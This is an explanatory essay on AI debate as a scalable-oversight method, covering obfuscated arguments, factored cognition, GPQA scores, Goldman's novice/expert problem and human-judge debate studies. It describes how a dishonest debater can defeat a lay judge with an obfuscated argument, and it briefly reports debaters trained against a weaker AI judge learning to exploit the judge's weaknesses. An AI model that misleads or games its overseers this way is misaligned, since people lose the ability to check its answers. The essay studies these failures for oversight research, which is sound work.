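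The human version can still be too long to use. If its length is the square of the number of steps in the machine computation, 1,000 steps become a million, and if it is the cube, they become a billion. The post gives the example of a language model that has learned quick heuristics from its training data. An argument in human-sized steps might then be as long as the data itself, and the AI system couldn't write it out, let alone get anyone to read it.

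Recursion was supposed to solve this problem. Alice writes out her 1,000 machine-sized steps, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. Alice expands only that step into 1,000 human-sized ones, and Bob again points to one, which the judge checks. If Bob knows which steps to point to, the judge never has to check a step only an expert can judge, and Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million.

### Every step checkable, and the flaw still hidden

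Bob may not know, and then he is up against an obfuscated argument, even if a layperson could check any one of its steps.

Someone who wants to argue that 2,021 is prime can turn each of the fourteen divisions into a separate claim, and thirteen of those claims are true. A judge who checks one at random has a one in fourteen chance of picking the only false one, that 43 does not divide 2,021.

Yet we can know that the argument is wrong without knowing where. If *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2<sup>*p*−1</sup> by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>2020</sup> by 2,021 leaves 661, so 2,021 is not prime, and we learn this without finding its factors, 43 and 47.

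We can check whether 2,021 is prime by trying all fourteen primes below its square root. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes that nobody has made public. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater runs a test that shows it is not prime, then offers a proof in two parts, that a lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and says that there is no prime factor below X and none above it.

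The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false. To say which one, they would need information about the factors that nobody knows how to compute. Guessing and splitting the range again doesn't help, because there are about 10<sup>305</sup> primes to rule out and all but a couple of the resulting claims are true. The dishonest debater can make the same kind of complaint, saying that the proof about the test must contain a mistake they can't locate.

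The judge can then tell the two arguments apart only by checking a great many steps, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If there were time to check them all, a program could read both arguments in full and no debate would be needed. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that a debater could verify with that power. In complexity theory terms, this reduces the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems where a checker with access to random numbers can verify a written proof of manageable length.

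They don't think RSA-2048 itself would cause trouble. The proof about the test is short, so a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor, and an opponent who can't find a mistake probably has no case. A reader of their post asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof, and in this example the judge probably could. But a long proof is different, and mathematicians have accepted false ones for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the gap.

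Barnes and colleagues ran into a milder case in a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far. Barnes, who was playing both sides, was confident that without friction they must, because otherwise you could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she argued that pressure is lower where water flows faster, so it must be higher in one of the pipes, and that higher pressure makes water squirt further. She was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step failed. It was probably the last one, since the water in the other pipe is already moving faster. A physicist could have found the mistake with pencil and paper, so the argument isn't hopelessly obfuscated. Still, the case shows that recognizing a wrong conclusion can be much quicker than finding the mistake in an argument for it.

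### Why the judge can't tell which problem they have

When an argument ends in a claim only a specialist can judge, the honest debater can point to the disputed step but can't show the judge that it is false. In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater doesn't know which step is false, though they could easily convince the judge if they did. The judge hears much the same thing in both cases, with one expert saying that a complicated argument holds, another saying that it doesn't, and neither producing a step that settles the matter. The honest debater can only say that they know the answer for other reasons, which often come from experience.

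An expert might notice that an argument looks deliberately obscure. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find a long argument about forces "a bit fishy", because arguments about energy are usually simpler. In quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. So a debater who says "my opponent has made this needlessly messy" may well be right, but only an expert can judge that claim. When a reader proposed debating whether an argument is obfuscated, Barnes replied that the honest debater's reason might be that they have done a lot of physics problems and that one approach "feels cleaner".

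Unfolding an expert-only leaf can also produce an obfuscated argument. Experts use their own concepts to find mistakes. A physicist who hears a claim about the displacement of an iceberg can tell at once whether it is right. If that claim is broken into forty small ones in a layperson's vocabulary, the physicist may no longer recognise the argument's structure or see which of the forty is wrong. Barnes and Christiano say that debate fails when a model's concepts let it answer the question quickly but don't help it find the flaw in an argument that follows a different route. A physicist can still keep all eight leaves of the ice-cube tree in mind, but it is much less certain that they could do so with a tree of more than sixty.

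So the honest debater can either stop early, at a claim the judge can't assess, or continue to a point where the debater can no longer control where the argument goes. The best stopping point is between the two, if one exists there.

### Does every sound belief have an argument a layperson could check?

The factored cognition hypothesis is more hopeful. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that any well-founded belief can be supported by some argument, perhaps an enormous one, whose every step an ordinary person can understand. Barnes and Christiano state a weaker form, that this is plausible for "a substantial proportion" of what a model knows. They describe the hypothesis as roughly equivalent to the claim that a person could work out the answer if they could hand sub-questions to copies of themselves, who could do the same. The argument needn't follow the reasoning that led to the belief,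 so a model can reach an answer by a shortcut nobody understands and still defend it with a longer argument that people can follow.

Some current work on debate depends on a hope of this kind. The speaker in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* hopes that whenever people rely on a system's answer, the chain of reasoning ends at a point where a human fully understood why the answer is correct, without deferring much to the model. If some sound beliefs can't be supported this way, people would have to do without those answers or defer to the model.

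The appeal to the Church–Turing thesis may support the hypothesis less strongly than it appears to. Suppose that a program reads chest X-rays by doing a billion multiplications per image. A layperson can check any one of them, and at one every ten seconds without a break would finish in a little over 300 years. They would then know for certain that the program's output is "tumour", but not that the patient has a tumour. For that they need a reason to trust the numbers inside the program, which came from a large collection of X-rays with known diagnoses.

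So the belief rests on a track record. Barnes told Filan how a debater would ordinarily defend one. The debater states a success rate for each half of the training data, and the opponent challenges whichever figure is wrong. Repeating this about twenty times narrows a million X-rays to a single patient, and a layperson can compare the program's answer with that patient's biopsy result. This case doesn't refute the factored cognition hypothesis, because the argument exists and the claims it ends in are easy to judge.

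The debaters can't use it, however, because a system that learned efficiently has kept only the rule and thrown away the details of individual cases, so the opponent doesn't know which half of the cases to challenge. The claim that only an expert could judge, "this rule works", has become an obfuscated argument. Barnes called it "completely unreasonable" to expect debaters to remember how a rule did on every example they ever saw. A hospital that keeps its biopsy results could solve the problem by looking them up, but a doctor who relies on thirty years of half-remembered patients has no such record.

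Expert judgments that rest on perception are harder to explain to a layperson. If we ask a radiologist why a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour, the answer might be that its edge is ragged and that ragged edges usually mean cancer. The claim that ragged edges usually mean cancer rests on a record of past cases. But the radiologist sees that the edge is ragged, and if the layperson doesn't see it, breaking down "ragged" only produces more claims about what is visible in the picture.

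Barnes gave a more hopeful example, in which helpers who know nothing about dog breeds use a written guidebook to label photographs. One version of the guidebook says that a husky is a big, fluffy, grey dog that looks rather like a wolf. Another says that a husky is any dog in a picture with snow in it. Both may fit the photographs that are already labelled, but the helpers can see that the snow rule is silly and use the other one to label new pictures. Words are enough to pass on what the expert sees in this case because everyone can already recognise fluff and pointed ears. That is less likely to work with shadows on an X-ray. Barnes also said that she knew of no version of the guidebook method that seemed likely to work in general. The difficulty is finding a form that people can read and that is still as easy to train as a neural network.

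A commenter on the 2024 post made the opposite case. The commenter agreed that "I learnt this from many relevant examples" is a central kind of argument, and raised one of the worst cases, a system that has learned to translate a language from texts in that language alone. Nobody could show the judge how to derive the meaning of any single word. But a liar would have to invent meanings that fit every other sentence too, and the commenter suspected that the lies would soon contradict each other. If that is right, a judge could catch a dishonest translator without being able to check any one translation. The commenter reported no test of the idea.

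## Can quotations, references and web search make a specialist's claim checkable?

A layperson who doubts that a floating ice cube pushes aside its own weight of water can look up Archimedes' principle in an encyclopaedia and see that the rule covers ice cubes. If the judge may use a reference book, that claim no longer needs a specialist. For harder claims, the best evidence comes from a test that used whole questions rather than single small claims.

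### Half an hour with the web

GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A"), published by David Rein and colleagues in 2023, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Specialists wrote the questions and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching. Two other specialists in the field then tried each question, as did three skilled people from outside the field, who were free to use the web. The outsiders could earn large bonuses for correct answers and spent more than half an hour per question on average, so haste probably doesn't explain their mistakes.

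*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA to test a method for spotting errors in AI systems' reasoning, reports that the outsiders got 34% of the answers right and the specialists 65%. Blind guessing would get 25%.

The specialists' score of 65% looks low for people working in their own field. Rein and colleagues read the specialists' comments and found that in a quarter of the cases where a specialist disagreed with the question's writer, the specialist later explained their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the score to 74%. Some of the remaining 26% of questions may contain errors, and others may be so hard that a second specialist gets them wrong without noticing.

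The average GPQA question counts as expert-only if the required accuracy is 60%, which the specialists reach and the outsiders don't, but not if it is 90%, which the specialists don't reach either.

### How much of the 34% is knowledge?

If outsiders know a share *k* of the answers and pick one of the four options at random for the rest, their accuracy is *A* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*A* − 0.25)/0.75. With the web and half an hour, the outsiders scored 34%, so by this estimate they knew about 12% of the answers, and they may have known some of those before searching. The same formula gives 53% for the specialists, or 65% if we use their corrected score.

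The 12% depends heavily on the assumption about guessing. If every outsider could rule out one wrong option on every question and guessed among the other three, they would score 33% without knowing any answers. But a good question writer includes wrong options that attract people who half understand the subject. If outsiders who don't know the answer pick the right option only 20% of the time, a score of 34% means they know 17.5% of the answers. Flawed questions also lower the figure. If 26% of the questions are flawed and nobody can know their answers, then outsiders who know 12% of all the answers know 16% of the answers to the sound questions.

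These figures are also for whole questions, so they measure the effect of search before anyone breaks a question down. One of the questions, from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a page that ranks AI models, illustrates the difference. Two quantum states last about a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second. Which of four energy gaps would let us clearly tell them apart: 10<sup>−4</sup>, 10<sup>−8</sup>, 10<sup>−9</sup> or 10<sup>−11</sup> electronvolts?

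A short-lived state's energy is blurred by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the state's lifetime. The constant is about 6.6 × 10<sup>−16</sup> electronvolt-seconds, so the blur of the shorter-lived state is about 6.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> electronvolts. Only the first option is larger than that.

The web has the formula and the constant, and the rest is one division. But the searcher has to realise that lifetimes blur energies, which the question doesn't mention. A debater could tell the judge this in one sentence, and the judge could look it up. So a judge with a debater's help might do much better than 34%. The question writers also set out to defeat search, so a judge with a browser would probably do better on ordinary questions.

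There is a little evidence about breaking such questions down. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had the AI model GPT-5-mini split questions from several tests into about nine subtasks each. People recruited online answered the subtasks the model was least sure of, and the model combined everything into a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and fell by 41.7 points on GPQA. The study tried this only on the tenth of each test where the model was least confident, about fifteen questions for GPQA, so the GPQA figure is very uncertain. It also had no opponent to point out a bad step.

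### The gap between the judge and the model

Most published model scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified only if at most one of the three outsiders answered it correctly and either both specialists did, or one did and the other admitted a clear mistake. When Rein and colleagues released GPQA, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on this subset. On 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's ranking with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it can no longer distinguish them by their scores.

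We can't compare these scores directly with the outsiders' 34%, because Diamond leaves out the questions on which outsiders did well. Xu and colleagues provide a better comparison, because their non-specialist online raters answered Diamond questions. Individual raters got 38.3% right, and the majority answer was right 44.3% of the time. A lay rater in 2026 did about as well as GPT-4 in 2023, and 57 percentage points worse than the best current model.

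People recruited online did better on GPQA's harder Diamond subset than skilled outsiders did on the full set, perhaps partly because three people are too few to show that a question is beyond outsiders. If 60% of outsiders could answer a question, there would still be a 35% chance that at most one of three got it right. Some Diamond questions are probably in the subset because the three people who tried them were unlucky, and another three would do better. Anyone who searches now may also find the published answers, since GPQA has been public for years.

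People can now ask an AI model instead of searching. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices took expert-level biology tests. Those with ordinary internet access got about 5% right, and those who could also use AI models got over 17%. This large improvement doesn't show that the novices could check the models' answers.

On the questions where their model was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed raters its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised the raters' accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right, and by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance, when it was wrong. The raters mostly seem to have adopted good suggestions without getting better at spotting bad ones. A judge in a debate needs to spot bad ones, because one of the two debaters is always wrong.

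### What a verified quotation proves

A computer can check a debater's quotation from Wikipedia or any other text by matching it word for word against the source, which proves that the words are there. Debates about a text that the judge can't see rely heavily on such quotations.

In a debate about a short story, a quotation is often enough to check a claim, because the story determines what happens in it. If the text says that the captain left at dawn, he left at dawn. A quotation from a medical textbook doesn't settle a claim about a patient in the same way, because someone has to decide whether the passage applies to that patient.

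Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a woman can safely take a drug. The honest debater says she can't, and quotes the leaflet, which warns against giving it to people with severe kidney disease. The judge looks up "severe" and finds that it usually means a filtration rate below 30. The dishonest debater quotes the woman's notes, which give her rate as 38. Every quotation is genuine and a layperson can follow every step, but the conclusion may be wrong. Laboratories usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and the estimate comes out too high for someone who has lost a lot of muscle. The honest debater can quote a textbook on this too, but whether this woman has lost enough muscle to put her true rate below 30 is still a question for a kidney specialist.

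The quotations here narrow the dispute from whether the drug is unsafe for this patient to a claim about one measurement, which a better test could settle. But the narrower claim is still expert-only for a judge who has only the quotations.

An honest debater can easily expose some misuses of quotation. If the opponent leaves out a sentence that reverses the meaning, the honest debater can quote it, and a judge without training can see the problem. It is harder to show that a true sentence doesn't apply. In the question about the two quantum states, a dishonest debater who had to defend 10<sup>−8</sup> electronvolts could quote a physics text saying that experimenters can locate the centre of a blurred energy to a tiny fraction of its width. This is true, and atomic clocks depend on it. A physicist would reply that telling two states apart "clearly" means that their blurs don't overlap, and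 the judge would have to decide which reading of the question is the normal one.

A debater also needs something to quote. The designers of the iceberg tree expected to lose one branch because they lacked a suitable passage. Much of what experts know from experience, such as when to reason about energy instead of forces, may not be written down in a form that settles a particular dispute.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judging whether a sentence was true could see an AI assistant's search results and verified quotations from websites. The idea was that this material might help even when the assistant's own verdict was wrong. In Xu and colleagues' summary of the result, simply showing people a model's output often didn't work, and the form of the help mattered.

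### Goldman's novice and two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) described the lay judge's position long before anyone proposed debate for AI systems. He imagined a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert before deciding whom to believe.

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice can't tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them. Some esoteric statements contain words the novice doesn't understand. Others, like the claim about the woman's kidneys, are clear, but the novice still can't check them. Goldman thinks esoteric statements make up a large part of most experts' arguments. He adds that even a novice who accepts the evidence is badly placed to judge how strongly it supports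 the conclusion. A novice who is given a quotation as evidence has the same problem.

A statement can be esoteric (only a specialist can judge it) at one time and exoteric (a novice can judge it too) at another. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only an astronomer could judge it, but on that day anyone outdoors there will be able to. Web search can have a similar effect if it finds a page that answers the question in words the novice understands. An expert-only leaf is then a claim that the judge still cannot assess after using all the time and tools available.

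Novices who can't judge a claim can still look for signs of which expert is more likely to be right. Goldman discusses five: the experts' credentials, their track records, whether other experts agree with them, whether they have an interest in one answer, and how well they argue. He thinks track records may be the best of these, since a novice can see that a mechanic's repairs work without understanding engines. On interests, he cites a 1999 comparison of published cancer drug studies, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

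When Goldman says an expert argues well, he means that the expert can answer the other side's evidence, which is more specific than debating skill. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never manages an answer. The novice can't tell whether the answers are any good, but can see that only one expert gives them. Goldman says this gives the novice some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think the first expert knows more.

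### When both experts are copies of one system

In debate as Irving and colleagues designed it, a system trains against itself, so the two debaters have the same knowledge and ability. Most of Goldman's signs therefore do not distinguish them.

| Sign | Two human experts | Two copies of one system |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | One may have better training. | Both had the same training. |
| Track record | One may have been right more often. | They share one record. |
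| Interests | One may be paid to reach a conclusion. | Both trained to win. |
| Agreement of others | Independent experts may side with one. | More copies add little. Other systems or people might add more. |
| Performance in the argument | One may answer every objection. | One may still answer every objection. |

Goldman shows why more copies add little. Suppose an expert accepts a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. A novice who starts at even odds should move to four to one, or 80%, on hearing the expert accept the claim. If a second, equally reliable expert independently accepts it, the odds multiply by four again, to sixteen to one, or 94%. But if the second expert would agree with the first whether the claim was true or false, the novice should stay at 80%. Goldman's example is a guru's followers, who believe whatever the guru believes and whom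 Goldman calls "merely his clones".

Copies of an AI system sometimes give different answers because their output is partly random. If a second copy agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, its agreement should raise a novice's confidence in the first answer only from 80% to 81%. Asking a hundred copies is therefore much more like asking one expert than asking a hundred experts.

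A judge could consult a different AI system or a human specialist, but this helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes from the AI that made the claim. If the specialist has to settle the claim, the lay judge is no longer supervising.

A judge can still compare how well two copies of a model argue, but Goldman's reason for relying on that comparison no longer applies. He infers from a better performance that the expert knows more. Two copies know the same things, so a difference in performance must come from chance or from the side each copy had to defend. The judge therefore has to assume that the true side is easier to argue, which is also the assumption behind debate. It fails against an obfuscated argument, where a novice who counts unanswered objections will side with the liar.

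Training also makes some signs in a system's performance less reliable. Goldman warns that smooth, quick replies are a poor guide, and cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argued that an expert's manner is especially untrustworthy when people can make money by seeming convincing. Training a system on the verdicts of lay judges similarly rewards it for sounding convincing. Contradictions, like the liar's in the quantum computing debate, are probably a more reliable sign.

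### Replies to Goldman

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but rejects the principle Goldman uses to show it. He says Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of gurus and rumours don't make the principle convincing.

If people tend to follow advisers who have been reliable, an adviser with many followers is more likely to be reliable, even if no follower has thought about the question at hand. Counting followers doesn't help much with AI systems, because a copy doesn't choose which system to be a copy of.

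*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply, distinguishes two ways novices can decide whom to believe, by trying to judge the issue or by trying to judge the people giving testimony. The paper grants that Goldman and his successors had very good reasons for choosing the second, because training gives experts a large advantage and novices are unlikely to settle the issue themselves.

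Debate is meant to let a novice judge a claim directly, by narrowing the dispute until it no longer takes a specialist to settle. Search and quotations help with this, and in the best case the judge only has to do a single division calculation. If the debate still ends in a claim only a specialist can judge, the judge has to judge the debaters instead. When the debaters are copies of one system, there is little to go on except how they argued.

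To show the judge how much weight to give an unanswered objection, experimenters could run many debates on questions with known answers and record how often the side that left an objection unanswered was wrong. This would be a track record in Goldman's sense, but for unanswered objections as a sign of error instead of for an expert. It would come from questions that specialists had already settled, though, and the sign might not be as reliable on questions that nobody has settled.

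## What happens when non-experts judge debates on questions they cannot answer?

Since 2023, several research groups have had lay judges decide debates on questions whose answers the researchers already knew, and counted how often the judges sided with the honest debater. The debaters always know more than the judge, but researchers can arrange this in two very different ways. They can let the debaters read a text that the judge can't see, or they can pick a subject in which the debaters have training, or an AI system's equivalent, and the judge has none.

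A judge who lacks only the text could read it in about twenty minutes, since the texts are usually short stories of about 5,000 words. The judge also needs no training to assess the final claims in a debate about a story. One story used in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) has a narrator who meets a man claiming to come from an Earth-like planet. A debater arguing that the narrator has no respect for the man quotes the narrator ending a conversation with "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." Anyone can see that this is curt. The judge can't tell whether the narrator changes his mind later, but the opponent has read the whole story and can quote the passage if he does.

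Most of the results with human judges come from debates about stories. A debate about an old science-fiction story can hardly end in a claim only a specialist can judge, because understanding the story takes no specialist training. A debate about kidney disease can end in such a claim, and a judge without medical training can't learn enough in twenty minutes to assess it. The debaters may also have nothing to quote that would help.

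The four main studies all asked judges questions with two possible answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and a study by Khan and colleagues, the questions were about a story the judge could not read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues asked about scientific and technological developments that few people have heard of. All four also compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

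| Study | Debaters | What the judge lacked | Right without help | Right with one adviser | Right with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | A story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | A story | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | A story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Training | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
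| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Familiarity with the topic | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

In the last two rows, "without help" refers to the first answers of people who later judged a debate. Those who later heard one adviser started at 61.4% and 51.3%, so both groups were slightly less accurate after hearing the adviser. Michael and colleagues did not test judges without help, but in 91% of their debates the judge's opening estimate was within five percentage points of 50%.

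### Debates about short stories

Both story studies took their questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions. They kept only the hard ones, which most readers given 45 seconds with the story got wrong and all readers given unlimited time got right. So ordinary readers can answer these questions once they have the text.

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The judge began by saying how likely each answer seemed. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then the judge and the debaters took turns. Each debater had 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of which could be verified quotations from the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

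A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1. Before deductions, judges who say 90% and are right 90% of the time can expect to score about −0.47. At 92% the figure is about −0.40, so a round that raises a judge's confidence from 90% to 92% is worth the 0.05 deduction.

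In debates between people, judges were right 84% of the time after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story, or about 170 words. Even with the whole story, they probably couldn't have done much better than 92.5%, because the debaters thought some of the official answers were arguable or wrong. Debate therefore took the judges four-fifths of the way from guessing (50%) to that limit. In 2022, debates of one or two rounds on the same kind of question had not improved judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that debaters are less likely to lie when they must keep defending a claim for as long as the judge has doubts.

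The judges were overconfident when they were most certain. After debates between people, answers they gave at least 95% probability were right 88% of the time. Flawed questions explain part of the gap. But the honest debater in OpenAI's physics trees often needed a judge who was 99% sure of a single claim, and these judges did not meet that standard on questions about the plots of short stories.

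AI debaters were poor in the summer of 2023. When GPT-4 argued both sides, judges did about as well as with a single GPT-4 adviser. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repeated. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

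Khan and colleagues got a much better result between December 2023 and January 2024. Their debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and another copy of the model, which hadn't seen the story, picked the most persuasive one. They hired 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained themselves best. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, and no judge saw two questions about the same story. They were right in 88% of debates, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

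Judges who could question the debaters between rounds were as accurate as judges who read a finished transcript. This is surprising, because an unnoticed misunderstanding had decided the debate about P and BPP. Perhaps there is less to misunderstand in a debate about a story.

### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Khan and colleagues found that 161 of the 953 verdicts were wrong, 12% of those in debates and 22% of those in consultancies. For each wrong verdict, they read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and noted every cause that contributed. Michael and colleagues did a similar analysis. The published percentages fit about 57 wrongly judged debates in Khan's study and 24 in Michael's. The table gives the share of these debates with each of the main causes, and a debate can have several.

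| Cause | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed something in the debate | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Debate was hard to follow | 4% | 9% |
| Answer was hard to show with quotations | Not listed | 26% |
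| Answer was only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% |

Both teams also list rarer causes, such as judges accidentally clicking the wrong answer or questions that depended on a subtle difference in meaning. None of the causes was a lack of specialist knowledge. In consultancies, the most common cause was that the judge couldn't get the decisive passage out of an adviser who was hiding it, which Khan and colleagues found in 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong.

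The last two rows come closest. Suppose a character is jealous throughout a story but is never described as jealous. A reader can tell from twenty small hints. The honest debater has room to quote four or five of them, and the opponent can explain each one away. The physicist who trusts a method because it has worked on hundreds of problems is in a similar position, since that evidence doesn't fit into the debate either. But a professor of literature who saw only the same five quotations might well be stuck too, because training can't replace the fifteen missing hints.

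Claims of this kind played a part in about 15 to 23 of the debates that Khan's judges got wrong, depending on how often the two causes occurred together. That is 3% to 5% of all the debates in the study. These figures leave out debates that ended in such a claim but that the judge got right, because Khan and colleagues classified only the mistakes.

Several judges answered each question in Khan's study, so the team could calculate how accurate a vote would have been. With six votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If six judges each make mistakes 12% of the time, independently of one another, a simple majority with ties broken at random is right 98.6% of the time. The voting results were close to this, so most of the mistakes came from one judge's slip or one debate's badly chosen quotations, not from the question itself. Voting would not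 fix mistakes on claims only an expert can judge. If laypeople can only guess, a majority of six is no more accurate than one person, and if they share a wrong intuition, it is less accurate.

The two teams found no claims that only an expert could judge because they had chosen questions that any patient reader can answer, so their results don't show that such claims are rare. Michael and colleagues wrote that they had tested only a limited kind of expertise gap, and that "honed expert intuition" or know-how about specialised tasks might not allow the short, quotable explanations that settled their debates. Khan and colleagues noted that a stronger model may know things it can't easily cite. Michael and colleagues also saw little sign of obfuscated arguments, but they noted that OpenAI's team had looked for tricky questions and they had not.

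### The same questions with and without a hidden text

Before settling on stories, Khan and colleagues tried debates without a hidden text, using an AI system as the judge, which is cheaper than hiring people. In one set of trials, GPT-4 debated questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, and Claude 2, a weaker model, judged. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered the questions alone. They also tried GPQA and found that the debaters lacked the knowledge to make a persuasive case for the right answer.

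That was in 2023, and the best model on Vals AI's ranking now gets nearly all of the hardest GPQA questions right, so debaters have the knowledge they lacked then. A second obstacle, which may have lasted longer, is that developers train their models to be honest. Debaters with a wrong answer to defend on MMLU often conceded, and a judge who sees a debater concede will pick the right answer without having checked anything. Khan and colleagues preferred stories partly because a long story usually contains something a debater can quote for the wrong side.

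*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs directly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges ranged from the same model down to the small Gemma 7B. The study used 128 questions from each of nine sets, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. In three of the sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. GPQA appeared twice, once with a hidden article that explains the answer and once with nothing hidden.

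Debate made judges more accurate than answering alone when they couldn't see the article. When nothing was hidden from them, debate helped a little or not at all, even though the debaters were stronger than most of the judges. Debate beat consultancy on every set, but Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably an easy baseline, since the adviser is wrong half the time.

Debates that end in claims only an expert can judge would produce this pattern. A weak judge can check a quotation, so it gains from a debate about an article, but it gains nothing from a debate about quantum mechanics that ends in a claim it can't assess. At least two other things would also produce it. A judge that can see everything the debaters see may ignore them and rely on its own answer, as Khan and colleagues observed. Developers also train models mostly to answer questions, so a model may judge debates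 badly on any subject. Kenton and colleagues suspected this of their judges and suggested training models to judge debates and repeating the trials with people.

In one experiment, the AI systems chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use them. A judge who heard one adviser was just as likely to believe it when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. When an opponent argued back, the judge did a little worse if the first debater's choice was right and a lot better if it was wrong. So an opponent's objections give even a weak judge some help.

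Results from 2026 with AI judges are still mixed. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate with several weaker models as judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. One 2026 study they review found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another, developers trained debaters against a weaker AI judge, which raised accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

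The questions are also getting harder. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses 620 cases from GPQA and two other tests, one of which covers 285 graduate-level fields and draws on law and medical exams. Strong models naturally disagreed on these cases, so no debater has to defend an answer it believes is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) trains a stronger model with rewards produced by debates before weak judges.

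However, AI judges are an uncertain guide to which claims a person could judge. Even a small language model has been trained on a great deal of organic chemistry text and can interpret the terms, but it may lose track of who has answered whom. An intelligent adult who has never studied chemistry can follow the exchange but doesn't know the terms. A claim that is too hard for one of these judges may therefore be easy for the other.

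### Lay judges and scientific disputes

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the first trials with people. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult questions, some of them from MMLU. They did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the assistant did alone. There was no second debater. The trial used a design called sandwiching, in which laypeople try to match specialists by using an AI system whose ability lies between the two groups.

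Rahman and colleagues had non-experts judge debates about 121 COVID-19 claims, taken from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. They chose 68 judges from 650 volunteers, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o, with relevant sources to cite, debated each claim for three rounds, and the judge could ask questions after each round. Sessions took about 11 minutes, close to the ten-minute limit that OpenAI's team set in 2019.

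After the debates, 70.1% of the verdicts were right, up from 63.2%, and the gain was the same size for both groups of judges. An opponent mattered most for people who had started with the right answer. Among judges with mainstream views who started out right, 87% were still right after a debate. When a single adviser argued against a correct first answer, only 39.5% kept it. Debate was less good at correcting mistakes, since about 43% of the mainstream judges who started out wrong ended up right.

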